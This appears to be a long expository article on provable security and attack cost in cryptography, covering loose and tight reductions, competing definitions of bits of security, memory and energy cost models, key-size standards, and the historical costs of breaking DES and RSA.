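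A user who wants the full guarantee from a loose proof must start from a harder problem. Bellare and Rogaway calculated that, under the original proof, full-domain hash needs a 3,447-bit modulus to match the guarantee that PSS gives with a 1,024-bit modulus. Signing time grows roughly with the cube of the modulus length, so each signature would take nearly 40 times as much computation.

### What does a loose reduction guarantee?

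The proof guarantees only the 52 bits in the table, but no public attack forges full-domain-hash signatures in anything like 2⁵² steps. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) gives four possible explanations for such a gap. One is that a better proof exists but nobody has found it yet. Coron's proof was an earlier improvement of this kind, adding nearly 29 bits to the guarantee without changing the scheme.

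A tight proof can also require a stronger assumption. Coron later published an argument that no reduction could avoid losing a factor of s, but Kakvi and Kiltz (2012), in *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited*, found a flaw in it. The argument applies only if the function is "certified", meaning that anyone can verify from the public key that no two inputs give the same output. RSA with its usual parameters is not certified. Kakvi and Kiltz then gave a tight proof for full-domain hash under the stronger assumption that the public key hides whether a given small prime divides (p − 1)(q − 1), where p and q are the secret primes.

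Sometimes there is only a persuasive informal argument that the gap does no harm. The remaining explanation is that an attack exists and the scheme really is easier to break than the problem is to solve. Koblitz and Menezes call this the "nightmare scenario" and argue that nobody should dismiss a large gap until they have ruled out such an attack.

Koblitz and Menezes give several examples of proofs that guarantee little at practical sizes. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator repeatedly squares a number modulo N, a product of two primes, and outputs a few bits each time. An asymptotic theorem shows that roughly log log N bits per squaring are safe, and some people took this to mean 9 bits for a 768-bit modulus. When Koblitz and Menezes put that size into one of the best concrete bounds, the bound guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was a huge negative number. The stream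 cipher QUAD also had a loose proof. Other researchers broke it at one of the three parameter sets for which its designers had reported speeds, and showed that the proof guaranteed nothing at another.

According to Koblitz and Menezes, standards bodies generally choose key sizes as if the reductions were tight. Users then get a scheme whose security proof does not support its key length.

Defenders of loose proofs value them for other reasons. *Another Look at Tightness II* (Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues, 2016) quotes a reviewer who called such proofs "powerful qualitative indicators of security". Bellare and Rogaway similarly rank full-domain hash above the signing standards of the time because those had no proof at all. The cryptographer Jonathan Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject cryptographic proofs for falling short of pure mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes agree with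 him on that, and accept that proofs impose discipline on designers and rule out whole categories of attack.

The original proof for full-domain hash rules out quick attacks, including any that exploit a design blunder to forge signatures in an afternoon on a laptop. A forger that always succeeds in T steps makes at most T queries, so the reduction inverts RSA in about T² steps. If inverting RSA with a 2,048-bit key takes at least 2¹¹² steps, T must be at least 2⁵⁶. But a well-funded attacker can carry out 2⁵⁶ steps, so the defenders' argument gives no reason to trust a 2,048-bit key against such an attacker.

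Tightness in time and success probability may not be enough. Auerbach and colleagues (2017) observe in *Memory-Tight Reductions* that a reduction can be tight in both and still need far more memory than the attack it starts from.

### From time and advantage to bits

A concrete theorem gives a whole range of times and advantages, while designers want one number. The usual definition takes the attack with the smallest ratio of cost T to advantage ε:

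bits of security = min log₂(T/ε).

For an ideal scheme with an n-bit key, trying every key takes 2ⁿ trials and always works, while guessing one key takes one trial and works with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Dividing the number of trials by the success probability gives 2ⁿ in both cases, so the scheme has n bits of security. The formula also matches the intuition that an attack with success probability ε should work after about 1/ε repetitions.

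That intuition suits search games, in which the attacker has to produce something like a key or a forged signature. In a distinguishing game, the attacker gives a one-bit answer and can be right half the time by guessing, so a single correct answer doesn't show that the attack works.

If a pseudorandom generator with an n-bit seed behaves like a random function, the number of seeds that make its first output bit 1 resembles the number of heads in 2ⁿ coin tosses. This number typically differs from 2ⁿ/2 by about 2^(n/2)/2, so the bit is slightly biased. An attacker who knows the direction of the bias can use this bit to distinguish the output from random in constant time, with an advantage of about 2^(−n/2), up to a small constant. The formula therefore gives a generator with a 128-bit seed only about 64 bits of security.

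A designer could balance the first bit, but some other test would still work. Lee (2024), in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage*, recalls an old result that every generator has some group of output bits whose XOR has a bias of about 2^(−n/2). This is because the generator can produce at most 2ⁿ different strings, so the squared biases of all the groups average around 2⁻ⁿ or more.

Nobody could make much use of a bias of 2⁻⁶⁴. Random fluctuations in the observed frequency over N trials are of order 1/√N, so detecting a bias of ε takes about 1/ε² trials, which is 2¹²⁸ here. If T/ε² replaces T/ε for distinguishing games, the generator again has 128 bits of security. Some researchers had used the squared formula for years without a general explanation of why it should apply to only one kind of game.

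In 2018, Daniele Micciancio and Michael Walter proposed a definition that lets the adversary answer "don't know". If the adversary gives an answer with probability α, and its answers are correct with probability β, they set δ = 2β − 1 and define the bits of security of a distinguishing game as the minimum of log₂(T/(αδ²)) over all adversaries, where T is the adversary's running time. The first-bit attack always answers, so α = 1 and its tiny δ is squared. An adversary that guesses an n-bit key, tests it and answers only if the key fits has α = 2⁻ⁿ and δ = 1, so the formula gives n bits, as it should. For search games with long secrets, their general definition gives the old formula.

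Lee reports that Shun Watanabe and Kenji Yasunaga criticized this definition in 2021 for lacking an operational meaning, because it does not measure the computation needed for any particular task. They defined bit security as the total computation needed to win with high probability when the attacker may repeat its basic attack. But they set up search and distinguishing games differently, so their definition does not provide the single framework that Micciancio and Walter had wanted.

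Lee's own definition uses an observer who sees only wins and losses. The observer compares the adversary with a dummy that ignores everything the challenger sends, and bit security is the logarithm of the work the adversary must do before the observer can tell them apart. In a search game the dummy almost never wins, so the adversary's first win is enough to tell them apart. An adversary that wins with probability ε needs about 1/ε games. In a distinguishing game the dummy wins half the time, and the observer needs about 1/ε² games if the adversary wins with probability ½ + ε. Lee derives these counts from the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The number of games is roughly one over the squared distance, which is about ε/2 between winning probabilities of 0 and ε, and about ε²/2 between ½ and ½ + ε.

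The new definitions matter for lattice schemes, many of which draw random errors from a bell-shaped distribution. Ordinary hardware can only approximate this distribution using numbers with 53 bits of precision. Under the old formula, the standard argument guaranteed only about 53 bits of security for an encryption scheme. Lee proves that λ/2 bits of precision, measured by Hellinger distance, are enough to preserve λ bits of security in any game, so the same hardware can support about 100 bits.

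The rival definitions still disagree about some attacks. Suppose an attack on an encryption scheme takes 2²⁰ steps, recovers one key in 2⁴⁰ and reports failure the rest of the time. Micciancio and Walter's formula gives 60 bits of security against it. Lee's observer sees only whether the adversary wins, which happens with probability ½ + 2⁻⁴¹, and needs about 2⁸² games to notice the advantage, so Lee's definition gives over 100 bits. An eavesdropper with access to 2⁴⁰ users could expect to read one user's messages after 2⁶⁰ steps, so the lower figure describes the danger better. However, Lee's definition covers games that the earlier ones do not, including the standard forgery game for signatures.

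### Precomputation and attacks that nobody can find

The first-bit attack requires knowing which value of the bit is more likely, and finding that out would take about 2¹²⁸ evaluations of the generator. The usual definitions ignore this work because they range over all algorithms that exist, and either "always bet on 1" or "always bet on 0" has the advantage. Cryptographers call an adversary non-uniform if it may receive such advice without the work of finding it being counted. Bellare and colleagues include the length of the adversary's program in its running time, so a large built-in table adds its size to the running time, but they don't count the computation that filled the table.

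Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange calculated in 2013 how far this lowers standard estimates. For P-256, an attacker who spends about 2¹⁷¹ steps building a table of 2⁸⁵ entries can then compute each discrete logarithm in about 2⁸⁵ steps. No real attacker could build the table, but the definition, taken literally, still gives the curve about 85 bits of security. Bernstein and Lange considered several repairs, such as counting the work of finding the algorithm or the hardware it occupies, and found that none solved the whole problem.

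Free advice was also central to a dispute about HMAC, a widely used method for attaching an authentication tag to a message. In 2006 Bellare published a new proof for NMAC, a close relative. Both build on a compression function, which mixes a message block into a c-bit state. The reduction used a pair of messages that maximizes a certain probability. Such a pair exists, but nobody has a practical way to find it. To get concrete numbers, Bellare assumed that key guessing was the best attack on the compression function and concluded that NMAC was secure up to about 2ᶜᐟ²/r queries on messages of r blocks.

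Koblitz and Menezes objected in 2012 that if a reduction uses advice without counting the time needed to find it, the compression function must resist attackers who get advice on the same terms. Those attackers can exploit a biased output bit, which is far more effective than guessing keys. For messages of 2²⁰ blocks, this lowers the guarantee from 2⁴⁴ queries to 2²² with the hash function MD5, and from 2⁶⁰ to 2³⁰ with SHA-1.

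Koblitz and Menezes called this a flaw in the proof, and the word "flaw" caused much of the anger. *The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein, 2012) quotes cryptographer Yehuda Lindell's reply that "there is actually no error", because the proof is in the non-uniform model. Bellare wrote to Koblitz that concrete security had been inherently non-uniform from the start. Many theorists regard the non-uniform model as the cautious choice, since a scheme that resists even attackers given advice they didn't have to compute also resists realistic ones. Koblitz and Menezes answer that the model strengthens the proof's assumption as well as its conclusion. The stronger assumption is hard to test, because it requires the compression function to resist even algorithms that nobody can find.

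Lindell was right that the theorem holds, but the figures of 2⁴⁴ and 2⁶⁰ do not follow from it, because they combine a non-uniform reduction with an estimate for ordinary attackers. A similar mistake affected WOTS-PRF, a hash-based signature scheme. Its designers put the loss in their reduction at 2⁶³, relying on an attack that exists but nobody knows how to find. Koblitz and Menezes report a corrected figure of about 2⁴¹⁶ for 256-bit values.

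### Attacking many keys at once

The games so far involve one key, but an attacker may only need to break one of many. Suppose 2⁴⁰ users each encrypt the same standard header under their own 128-bit keys. The attacker stores the 2⁴⁰ ciphertexts in a table, encrypts the header under one trial key after another, and looks up each result. Each trial tests all the users' keys at once, so the attacker can expect to find one of them after about 2⁸⁸ trials, instead of the roughly 2¹²⁸ needed to find a particular user's key, a loss of 40 bits of security.

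The obvious reduction from many users to one guesses which user the attacker will break and places the single-user challenge there. With u users, it succeeds once in u times, so the proof loses a factor of u. Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2012), in *Another look at tightness*, studied this reduction for message authentication codes, the class of schemes that includes HMAC. They found an attack u times faster than the best generic attack on a single user, so the loss in the proof corresponded to a real weakness.

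*On the Adaptive Security of MACs and PRFs* (Morgan, Pass and Shi, 2020) shows that when attackers can also seize the keys of users they choose during the attack, no reduction that treats the attacker as a black box can give a tight proof from standard assumptions. A practical remedy is a longer key. With 256-bit keys, the table attack on 2⁴⁰ users would still take 2²¹⁶ trials. Designers can also mix a different random value into each user's encryptions, so that one trial no longer tests every user's key.

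Standards bodies have occasionally acted on this kind of loss. Bernstein found an error in a proof that Schnorr signatures, which rely on discrete logarithms, are as secure with many users as with one. He also showed that hashing the public key along with the message restores a tight reduction, and the Internet Engineering Task Force made this step mandatory in its standard. Koblitz and Menezes find the decision odd, because even the known proofs for a single user are very loose.

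Elliptic-curve keys avoid the multi-user loss if everyone uses the same curve. Given one public key kP, where P is the curve's starting point, a reduction can add known random multiples of P to make any number of keys that look independent. An attacker who finds the secret behind any of them can subtract the known multiple to get k. If each user has a different curve, no such tight reduction is known. Tightness alone therefore favors a shared curve. Koblitz and Menezes say this defies common sense and use the case to warn against choosing designs that way. A shared curve also makes precomputation more worthwhile, because an attacker could use one table against every user.

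## How should the cost of an attack be counted?

The formula for bits of security divides the cost of an attack by its success probability, but it does not specify the unit of cost. Trying every 128-bit AES key takes 2¹²⁸ trial encryptions, which gives the usual figure of 128 bits. *CryptAttackTester* (2023), a software project that describes attacks as sequences of single-bit operations, puts the median cost of the same search at just under 2^141.89 operations. The median search ends after half the keys, so each trial takes about 30,000 bit operations. Trying all the keys would take twice as many, so the same cipher has nearly 143 bits of security when cost is counted in bit operations instead of trial encryptions.

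The choice of unit matters because some attacks run on tiny circuits and others need an enormous memory, so changing the unit shifts the estimates for different attacks by different amounts.

### Counting operations

Most published estimates count operations and ignore the cost of memory. In *Cost versus operations*, Bernstein objects that a fast operation inside a tiny circuit costs far less than a random access to a large memory, although each counts as one operation.

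An old attack on elliptic curves shows how much this can matter. The attacker knows a starting point P and a public key Q = kP on a curve with n points, and wants to find k. In Daniel Shanks's method, the attacker picks a number a close to √n and stores aP, 2aP, 3aP and so on, up to nP, in a table. The attacker then computes Q, Q + P, Q + 2P and so on until one of them is in the table. If Q + jP equals iaP, then k is ia − j. On the standard curve P-256, building the table takes about 2¹²⁸ additions, and the search takes at most about as many again.

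Shanks's method takes about as many operations as Pollard's rho, the standard attack. But Shanks's table would have 2¹²⁸ entries, or about 10⁴⁰ bytes, while Pollard's method needs to store only a few points.

### Charging for memory and wires

Wiener (2003), in *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks*, defines the cost of an attack as the number of hardware components multiplied by the time the attack occupies them. The components include processors, wires and all memory cells, even idle ones, since nobody else can use them while the attack is running. Shanks's attack on P-256, run on a single processor, occupies 2¹²⁸ memory cells for 2¹²⁸ steps, so it costs 2²⁵⁶.

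Adding processors lowers this figure. A second processor working from the same table halves the time and adds almost nothing to the hardware. Bernstein's 2005 paper *Understanding brute force* opens by rejecting the "widespread myth" that parallelizing a computation cannot improve its price-performance ratio. *How big a speedup through storage?* (de la porte, 2014) quotes this line.

Wiring limits the gain. Suppose p processors constantly request data from random places in a shared memory. About p wires must then run across the machine. If the machine is a cube with sides of length s, the wires fill a volume of about p × s, which must fit into s³. So s must be at least about √p, and the wires take up about p^(3/2) units of space. With a million processors, that is a thousand units of wire for each one. Wiener proves that no other layout does better.

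An attack that performs T operations on p processors with a memory of size m therefore needs about m + p^(3/2) components for a time of T/p. Adding processors lowers the full cost until p reaches about m^(2/3), beyond which the wiring needs more components than the memory. The full cost at that point is T × m^(1/3), which for Shanks's attack on P-256 is about 2¹⁷¹, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. On a flat machine, such as a single chip, wiring grows as p² and the lowest full cost is T × m^(1/2), or 2¹⁹². For the same attack, counting only operations gives 2¹²⁸, and multiplying operations by memory gives 2²⁵⁶.

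Wiener answers the objection that wires are thin and cheap by arguing that long, fast connections need repeaters at regular intervals, which take up space and cost money. He also shows that his results for the best designs would be the same if wires had no thickness, because wiring never dominates the cost of those designs.

Wiener accepts that counting only operations is the cautious choice when picking a key size, since a later attack may not need the memory.

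### Parallel collision search

Pollard's rho avoids the memory that Shanks's attack needs by taking a pseudorandom walk over the points of the curve. Each step adds P, adds Q or doubles the current point, and the current point determines which. N visited points form about N²/2 pairs, and each pair coincides with probability 1/n, so the walk is expected to revisit a point after about √(πn/2) steps. The revisited point gives an equation that can be solved for k.

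A single walk is hard to speed up because each step needs the result of the one before. Running many separate walks helps little, because each processor waits for its own walk to repeat. As a result, 10,000 processors finish only 100 times sooner than one.

Van Oorschot and Wiener (1996), in *Parallel Collision Search with Cryptanalytic Applications*, made the speedup proportional to the number of processors. They call a point distinguished if it has some easily checked property, such as 32 leading zero bits. The attack then runs as follows:

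1. Each processor picks random numbers a and b and starts at the point aP + bQ.
2. It walks by the common rule, updating a and b so that the current point always equals aP + bQ.
3. When it reaches a distinguished point, it sends the point and its a and b to a central list, then starts again from a new random point.
4. If two walks ever touch, they follow the same path from there on and end at the same distinguished point, which then appears in the list twice.
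5. The two entries give aP + bQ = cP + dQ, so k = (a − c)/(d − b) modulo n.

Any two points that the processors visit can collide, even though the list holds only a tiny fraction of them. With m processors and a proportion θ of distinguished points, the expected time is √(πn/2)/m + 1/θ steps. The second term is the expected number of steps from the collision to the next distinguished point.

Van Oorschot and Wiener designed a $10 million machine to attack a proposed elliptic-curve system. The hard part was finding a logarithm in a subgroup of about 10³⁶ points. The curve's designers had estimated that 1,000 devices would need 1,500 years. The $10 million machine would have used 25 million small processors and 16 gigabytes of memory and taken 32 days, including less than three for the final walk. Shanks's method would have needed a table of about 10¹⁸ entries. At the paper's price of $50 per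 megabyte, the memory alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars.

By every measure so far, computing a discrete logarithm on a curve with n points takes about √n work. The same technique finds hash collisions without a large table.

An operation count leaves out the memory needed to attack double encryption. Suppose someone encrypts with DES twice, under two independent 56-bit keys. An attacker who knows one message and its ciphertext can encrypt the message under all 2⁵⁶ first keys, store the results, and decrypt the ciphertext under each possible second key until a match appears. The second key adds almost nothing to the operation count, which is about 1.5 × 2⁵⁶, but this attack also needs a table of 2⁵⁶ entries.

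Collision search against double DES can work with a smaller table, but only one of the roughly 2⁵⁶ collisions reveals the keys, so the machine has to find a great many. Van Oorschot and Wiener estimated that a $10 million machine would take four years, and concluded that double DES is 17 bits stronger than single DES. Quadrupling the budget makes the attack eight times faster, a larger gain than usual, because it buys both more processors and more memory.

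### Comparing attacks at the same price

Chip designers have long multiplied a circuit's area by its running time to get an area-time cost. In *The notion of computation cost*, Bernstein prices the hardware in dollars, which gives a cost in dollar-seconds. Key search costs the same number of dollar-seconds at any speed, because twice as many circuits finish in half the time.

In the slides for *Understanding brute force*, Bernstein proposes a simple test for a new attack. The attack has to be faster than a key-search machine of the same price with the same chance of success. He writes that most papers get this wrong, and cites an attack said to break nine rounds of the cipher Serpent with a 256-bit key. That attack needed a more expensive machine and more time than trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys.

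The comparison should also use a cost-efficient key-search machine. Bernstein's example of a "silly" machine is a $512 desktop computer that tests about 2¹³ AES keys per dollar-second. Most of its price goes to parts that don't help the search. A purpose-built machine from the late 1990s tested 2¹⁹ DES keys per dollar-second.

The paper applies the same reasoning to an attack on eight of the 14 rounds of AES with a 256-bit key. The attack takes time 2²⁰⁴ and needs 2¹⁰⁴ bits of memory. If a key-search circuit costs as much as a million bits of memory, the money spent on the attacker's memory would buy 2⁸⁴ such circuits, which could test every key in the time of 2¹⁷² trials. Whether the eight-round attack beats key search depends on how well its work can be divided among processors. If it has to run on one processor, it is slower than those circuits by a factor of about 2³². If many processors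 could share its steps freely, Wiener's formula would put its full cost near 2²³⁹, which is less than that of key search.

Two attacks with the same area-time cost can also pose different threats to a user. In *Analysis of Bernstein's Factorization Circuit*, Lenstra, Shamir and colleagues compare Alice's planned $1 million device, which breaks a key in 50 years, with Bob's planned $50 million device, which takes one year. The two have the same area-time cost. If each attacker has $1 million to spend, only Alice is a threat. If each has $50 million and many keys to break, both pay the same per key, but Bob can read his first victim's messages after a year. Lenstra and colleagues argue that a careful user should assume she will be the first victim.

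### The number field sieve

In factoring, the choice of cost measure changes the exponent in the estimate. The number field sieve, the best known classical method for breaking large RSA keys, has two main steps. The first collects relations, which are pairs of numbers whose associated values factor entirely into small primes. The second looks for a set of relations that, when multiplied together, contain every prime an even number of times. The product gives two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the RSA modulus N, and these give the attacker a good chance of finding a factor of N.

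The second step is a matrix problem. With D primes in use, the matrix has about D rows and D columns, and nearly all its entries are zero. A larger D makes relations easier to find but the matrix harder to solve, so the best D depends on the cost of the matrix step.

Running times for this method are usually written as L(α), which stands for

exp((α + o(1)) (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where o(1) is a correction that vanishes as N grows. According to Bernstein, in *The cost of NFS for very large integers*, conventional implementations take time L(1.901) on a machine of size L(0.950). With memory free, the cost is L(1.901). As an area-time product it is about L(2.852). At 1,024 bits, with the correction ignored, the gap between these two figures is about 43 bits.

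In 2001, Bernstein proposed spreading the matrix over a square grid of D tiny processors. Solving the matrix means multiplying it by a vector about D times. A single processor needs about D steps for each multiplication and occupies memory of size D, so the area-time product for the whole calculation is D³. On the grid, data only has to cross √D cells, so each multiplication takes about √D steps and the area-time product falls to D^(5/2), even though the grid performs more operations because all D cells work at every step. Readjusting D for the grid reduces the time to L(1.185) and the machine size to L(0.790), for a product of L(1.976). Wiener's three-dimensional wiring reduces this to L(1.950).

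Bernstein calculated that, for very large numbers, the circuits could factor integers with 3.009 times as many digits at the same cost. Lenstra and colleagues put the improvement at 1.17, because they compared the circuits with an attack that already collected relations with little memory, by testing candidates with a method based on elliptic curves. Bernstein replied in *3 versus 1.17* by splitting his figure into three factors: 1.104 from better tuning of conventional computers, 2.337 from low-memory relation collection and 1.166 from the matrix circuit. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the gain from low-memory relation collection was new. Bernstein argues that earlier cost analyses had not mentioned how cost-effective the low-memory methods were.

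None of these ratios can be applied directly to a 1,024-bit key, because the correction that vanishes for very large keys is still significant at that size. Lenstra and colleagues designed a better circuit and estimated that, if the matrix was as small as they hoped, a device costing a few thousand dollars could finish the matrix step within a day. Relation collection would then be the only real obstacle, and they found that making the matrix step cheaper could not speed it up much. They concluded that 1,024-bit keys were as secure as many had believed. Bernstein thought that conclusion premature, because their estimate for relation collection assumed 30 million ordinary one-gigahertz computers running for a year. Purpose-built circuits might do the same operations for far less money.

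### Joules and dollars

Bitcoin mining provides a good estimate of what simple operations cost, because competition has pushed mining machines close to the limits of current chip technology. A recent machine uses about 15 joules per trillion hashes, each of which applies the hash function SHA-256 twice. At that rate, 2⁸⁰ hashes take 1.8 × 10¹³ joules, or about five million kilowatt-hours. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $250,000.

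Each extra bit doubles the cost of the attack, which is about $260 million at 2⁹⁰ hashes and about $7 × 10¹⁹ at 2¹²⁸, roughly 600,000 times the yearly output of the world economy. A machine that used 10 joules instead of 15 would lower the estimate by little more than half a bit.

The attacker also has to pay for hardware. Suppose a machine that does 200 trillion hashes a second costs $3,000 and lasts four years. Computing 2⁸⁰ hashes in a year takes about 190 machines, which cost $575,000. Computing them in a day takes 70,000 machines, which cost $210 million. The electricity cost is the same either way. If the attacker keeps the machines busy for all four years, this attack's share of the hardware cost is also the same, about $144,000, and the total with electricity is about $400,000. This is the area-time cost in dollars. As in the example of Alice and Bob, it doesn't reflect whether an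 attacker can raise the $210 million.

A real attacker could not just buy mining machines, because they compute only Bitcoin's hash. Designing and producing a different chip on a modern process costs tens of millions of dollars or more. This could exceed all other costs combined for an attack of 2⁸⁰ steps, but would hardly matter for one of 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Energy estimates based on ordinary computers are much higher. Arjen Lenstra, Thorsten Kleinjung and Emmanuel Thomé proposed measuring security by how much water the energy needed for an attack could boil. *Measuring cryptographic strength in liters of boiling water* gives the volume for an n-bit key as 6.777 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 2ⁿ liters. A 65-bit key corresponds to an Olympic swimming pool, and a 114-bit key to all the water on Earth. Heating a liter from 20°C to boiling takes about 335,000 joules, so the formula works out to 23 billionths of a joule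 per trial. A mining chip uses about 1,500 times less energy per hash, which lowers the security estimate by between 10 and 11 bits.

The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. On the water scale, that is enough to break a 91-bit key. Mining chips could compute about 2¹⁰² hashes with the same energy.

At the energy use of today's mining chips, computing 2¹²⁸ hashes would take about 47 million years of the world's electricity. The physical minimum is much lower. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each of the 2^141.89 bit operations in an AES-128 search erased one bit at that minimum, the search would use about 140 years of the world's electricity. Nobody knows how to build a computer that runs near this limit, but the claim that 128-bit keys are safe for energy reasons depends on the state of technology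 rather than physical law.

Custom chips help more with some problems than with others. Wiener (1997) notes that DES is slow in software but compact and fast in hardware, and says the same of most other block ciphers and of attacks on elliptic curves. Van Oorschot and Wiener name factoring as an exception, because general-purpose computers are fairly well suited to it.

### Setting key sizes

The US standards agency NIST publishes the most widely used table of equivalent key sizes in its key-management guideline, SP 800-57. The guideline defines strength by the number of operations needed to break a key.

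| Strength in bits | RSA modulus | Elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | 2,048 | 224 |
| 128 | 3,072 | 256 |
| 192 | 7,680 | 384 |
| 256 | 15,360 | 512 |

Each entry in the elliptic-curve column is twice the strength, because parallel collision search takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve. This assumes no better attack exists, an assumption that the official advice of December 2026 put in doubt for 256-bit curves. The RSA column follows the operation count of the number field sieve. NIST's guidance on testing cryptographic products has a formula for other lengths, with a constant that sets the strength of a 1,024-bit modulus at 80 bits. The formula gives 110 bits for a 2,048-bit modulus and 132 for a 3,072-bit one, which the table rounds to 112 and 128.

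In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul assumed that 56-bit DES keys gave adequate commercial protection in 1982. They also assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. Together these trends add about 0.77 bits a year to the required key length, so a key that had to be safe in 2020 needed 86 bits. For RSA, they further assumed that better mathematics would halve the work of factoring every 18 months, and they recommended a 1,881-bit modulus for 2020.

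In *A Cost-Based Security Analysis of Symmetric and Asymmetric Key Lengths* (2000), Robert Silverman of RSA Laboratories gave the attacker a budget of $10 million and priced memory at about 50 cents per megabyte. A machine for factoring a 1,620-bit modulus would need 120 terabytes of memory, so the budget would buy only about a sixth of one. He therefore treated 1,620-bit RSA as equivalent to a 128-bit symmetric key.

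The table below compares the methods. The last two entries in its right-hand column extend the published scales using the usual L(1.923) formula for the basic number field sieve.

| Method | What it counts | RSA bits matching an 80-bit key | RSA bits matching a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverman | Dollars, including memory | 760 | 1,620 |
| NIST | Operations | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé | Energy | 1,130 | about 3,060 |
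| Lenstra and Verheul | Operations, with future progress | about 1,460 | about 6,800 |

Lenstra and Verheul's estimates are large mostly because of the progress they assume. Their method first calls for 128-bit keys in about 2076, by which time mathematical advances alone would have made factoring 2⁵¹ times easier. Without that assumption, a 128-bit key corresponds to a modulus of about 3,200 bits, close to NIST's figure. The energy scale also gives a result close to NIST's, because it extrapolates from the energy measured in factoring one 768-bit number, using the same growth formula.

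Silverman's numbers are low because he included the cost of memory and assumed that attackers would continue to need it. That assumption looks weak because, within two years, Bernstein and Lenstra's group described low-memory methods and small matrix circuits. Bernstein also objected to how Lenstra and Verheul converted operation counts into costs. They priced operations at the speed of a $100 computer with a 450-megahertz processor and treated the result as a minimum cost. He called this "simply wrong", since an attacker could replace much of the computer's memory with working circuits at a similar price. Including the cost of memory, or pricing operations on a general-purpose computer, can therefore make a key look stronger than it is. For a key that has to last decades, NIST's operation count is the safer guide, provided that each operation is assigned a low cost.

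Keys with equal strength in NIST's table can still cost different amounts to break. In van Oorschot and Wiener's designs, one step on the elliptic curve took about 40 times as many dollar-seconds as one step of a hash-collision search, partly because the curve design used older chip technology. The keys also differ in the chance that an unfinished attack succeeds, which the tutorial *128 bits of security* explains for key search. An attacker who performs 2⁸⁸ steps has one chance in 2⁴⁰ of finding a given AES-128 key. In a collision search, the chance of success grows slowly at first because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points. After 2⁸⁸ steps against a 256-bit curve, it is only about one in 2⁸¹.

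## What has it cost to break real keys?

For DES, RSA and the hash function SHA-1, people published estimates of the resources needed for an attack years before anyone carried one out. Some estimates were close, and one was wrong by a factor of trillions.

### DES

DES became a US government standard in 1977, with a 56-bit key. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*, described a $20 million machine for breaking it. A million custom chips would each test one key per microsecond, so together they could try all 2⁵⁶ keys in about 20 hours. An average search would end halfway, after about 10 hours, so if the machine ran for five years, each key would cost about $5,000. The National Bureau of Standards, which had issued DES, disputed the estimate. In 1981 Diffie raised it to $50 million for the machine and two days for the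 search.

Michael Wiener published a much cheaper design in 1993. His machine would cost $1 million and use 57,600 chips to find a key in three and a half hours on average. Spread over five years of use, the price would come to about $80 per key. No one is publicly known to have built it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that took 56 hours in July 1998 to find the key to a challenge message from RSA Laboratories. The machine had 1,856 chips with 24 search units each. Each unit decrypted a block of the message with one key after another and flagged any key whose output could be text. An ordinary computer then checked the flagged keys. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and had covered a quarter of the possible keys when it found the right one. An average search would take four and a half days, so each key would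 cost about $630 if the machine ran for five years.

Diffie and Hellman were right that a wealthy attacker could build such a machine, but their price was probably too low for 1977. If computing power per dollar had doubled every 18 months, it would have grown about 16,000-fold by 1998, yet the foundation's cost per key was still about an eighth of their estimate. The foundation's machine was also expensive for its time. Its chips were slightly faster than those in Wiener's design, but the machine cost about $135 per chip, compared with $17 for his, partly because the foundation made so few chips and included design work in the total.

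Hardware alone accounts for the fall in the price of breaking a DES key. The best mathematical attack on DES, which Mitsuru Matsui demonstrated in 1994, needs far less computation than key search, but it requires about 2⁴³ message blocks with their encryptions, or 140 terabytes of data. Key search therefore remained the practical method. In 2006 researchers in Bochum and Kiel built a machine from 120 reprogrammable chips for about $10,000. It found a DES key in less than nine days on average.

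### RSA-129

The best-known forecast of how long it would take to break RSA appeared in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column in August 1977. Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, had estimated that factoring a 125-digit RSA modulus would take 40 quadrillion years. The column also offered $100 for decrypting a message protected by a 129-digit modulus, later called RSA-129.

RSA-129, a 129-digit number published as a challenge in 1977, was factored 17 years later, in April 1994. Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland coordinated about 600 volunteers, who ran the quadratic sieve, a factoring method, on some 1,600 machines. They spent six months collecting relations, and a supercomputer then finished the job. The whole computation took about 5,000 MIPS-years, meaning 5,000 years on a computer that executes a million instructions per second.

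Better mathematics does not explain an error of this size. When Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA in 1978, their paper gave a formula for the fastest factoring method they knew of:

e^√(ln n · ln ln n) operations.

For RSA-129 this gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 19,000 years at one operation per microsecond. Rivest's estimate was two trillion times longer, and the volunteers did about a quarter as much work. An operation in the formula isn't exactly a machine instruction, so the close match is partly luck. Still, anyone who had used the formula and allowed for a few thousand faster machines would have seen that RSA-129 could be factored.

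*Factorization of RSA-130* (1996) reports that a better algorithm, the number field sieve, factored a number one digit longer than RSA-129 in a fraction of the computer time.

The price of factoring a 512-bit number depends heavily on the algorithm. The first public factorization of a 512-bit RSA challenge number, RSA-155, took from January to August 1999. By 2015, Luke Valenta and colleagues could do the same job with the number field sieve in about four hours, for $75 on rented servers (*Factoring as a Service*). Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* (2026) runs the older quadratic sieve on graphics processors (GPUs) and needs about 700 GPU-hours for RSA-155. At $3.50 an hour, that is about $2,500, roughly 30 times as much as the 2015 price, even with hardware 11 years newer.

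### Factoring records since 2009

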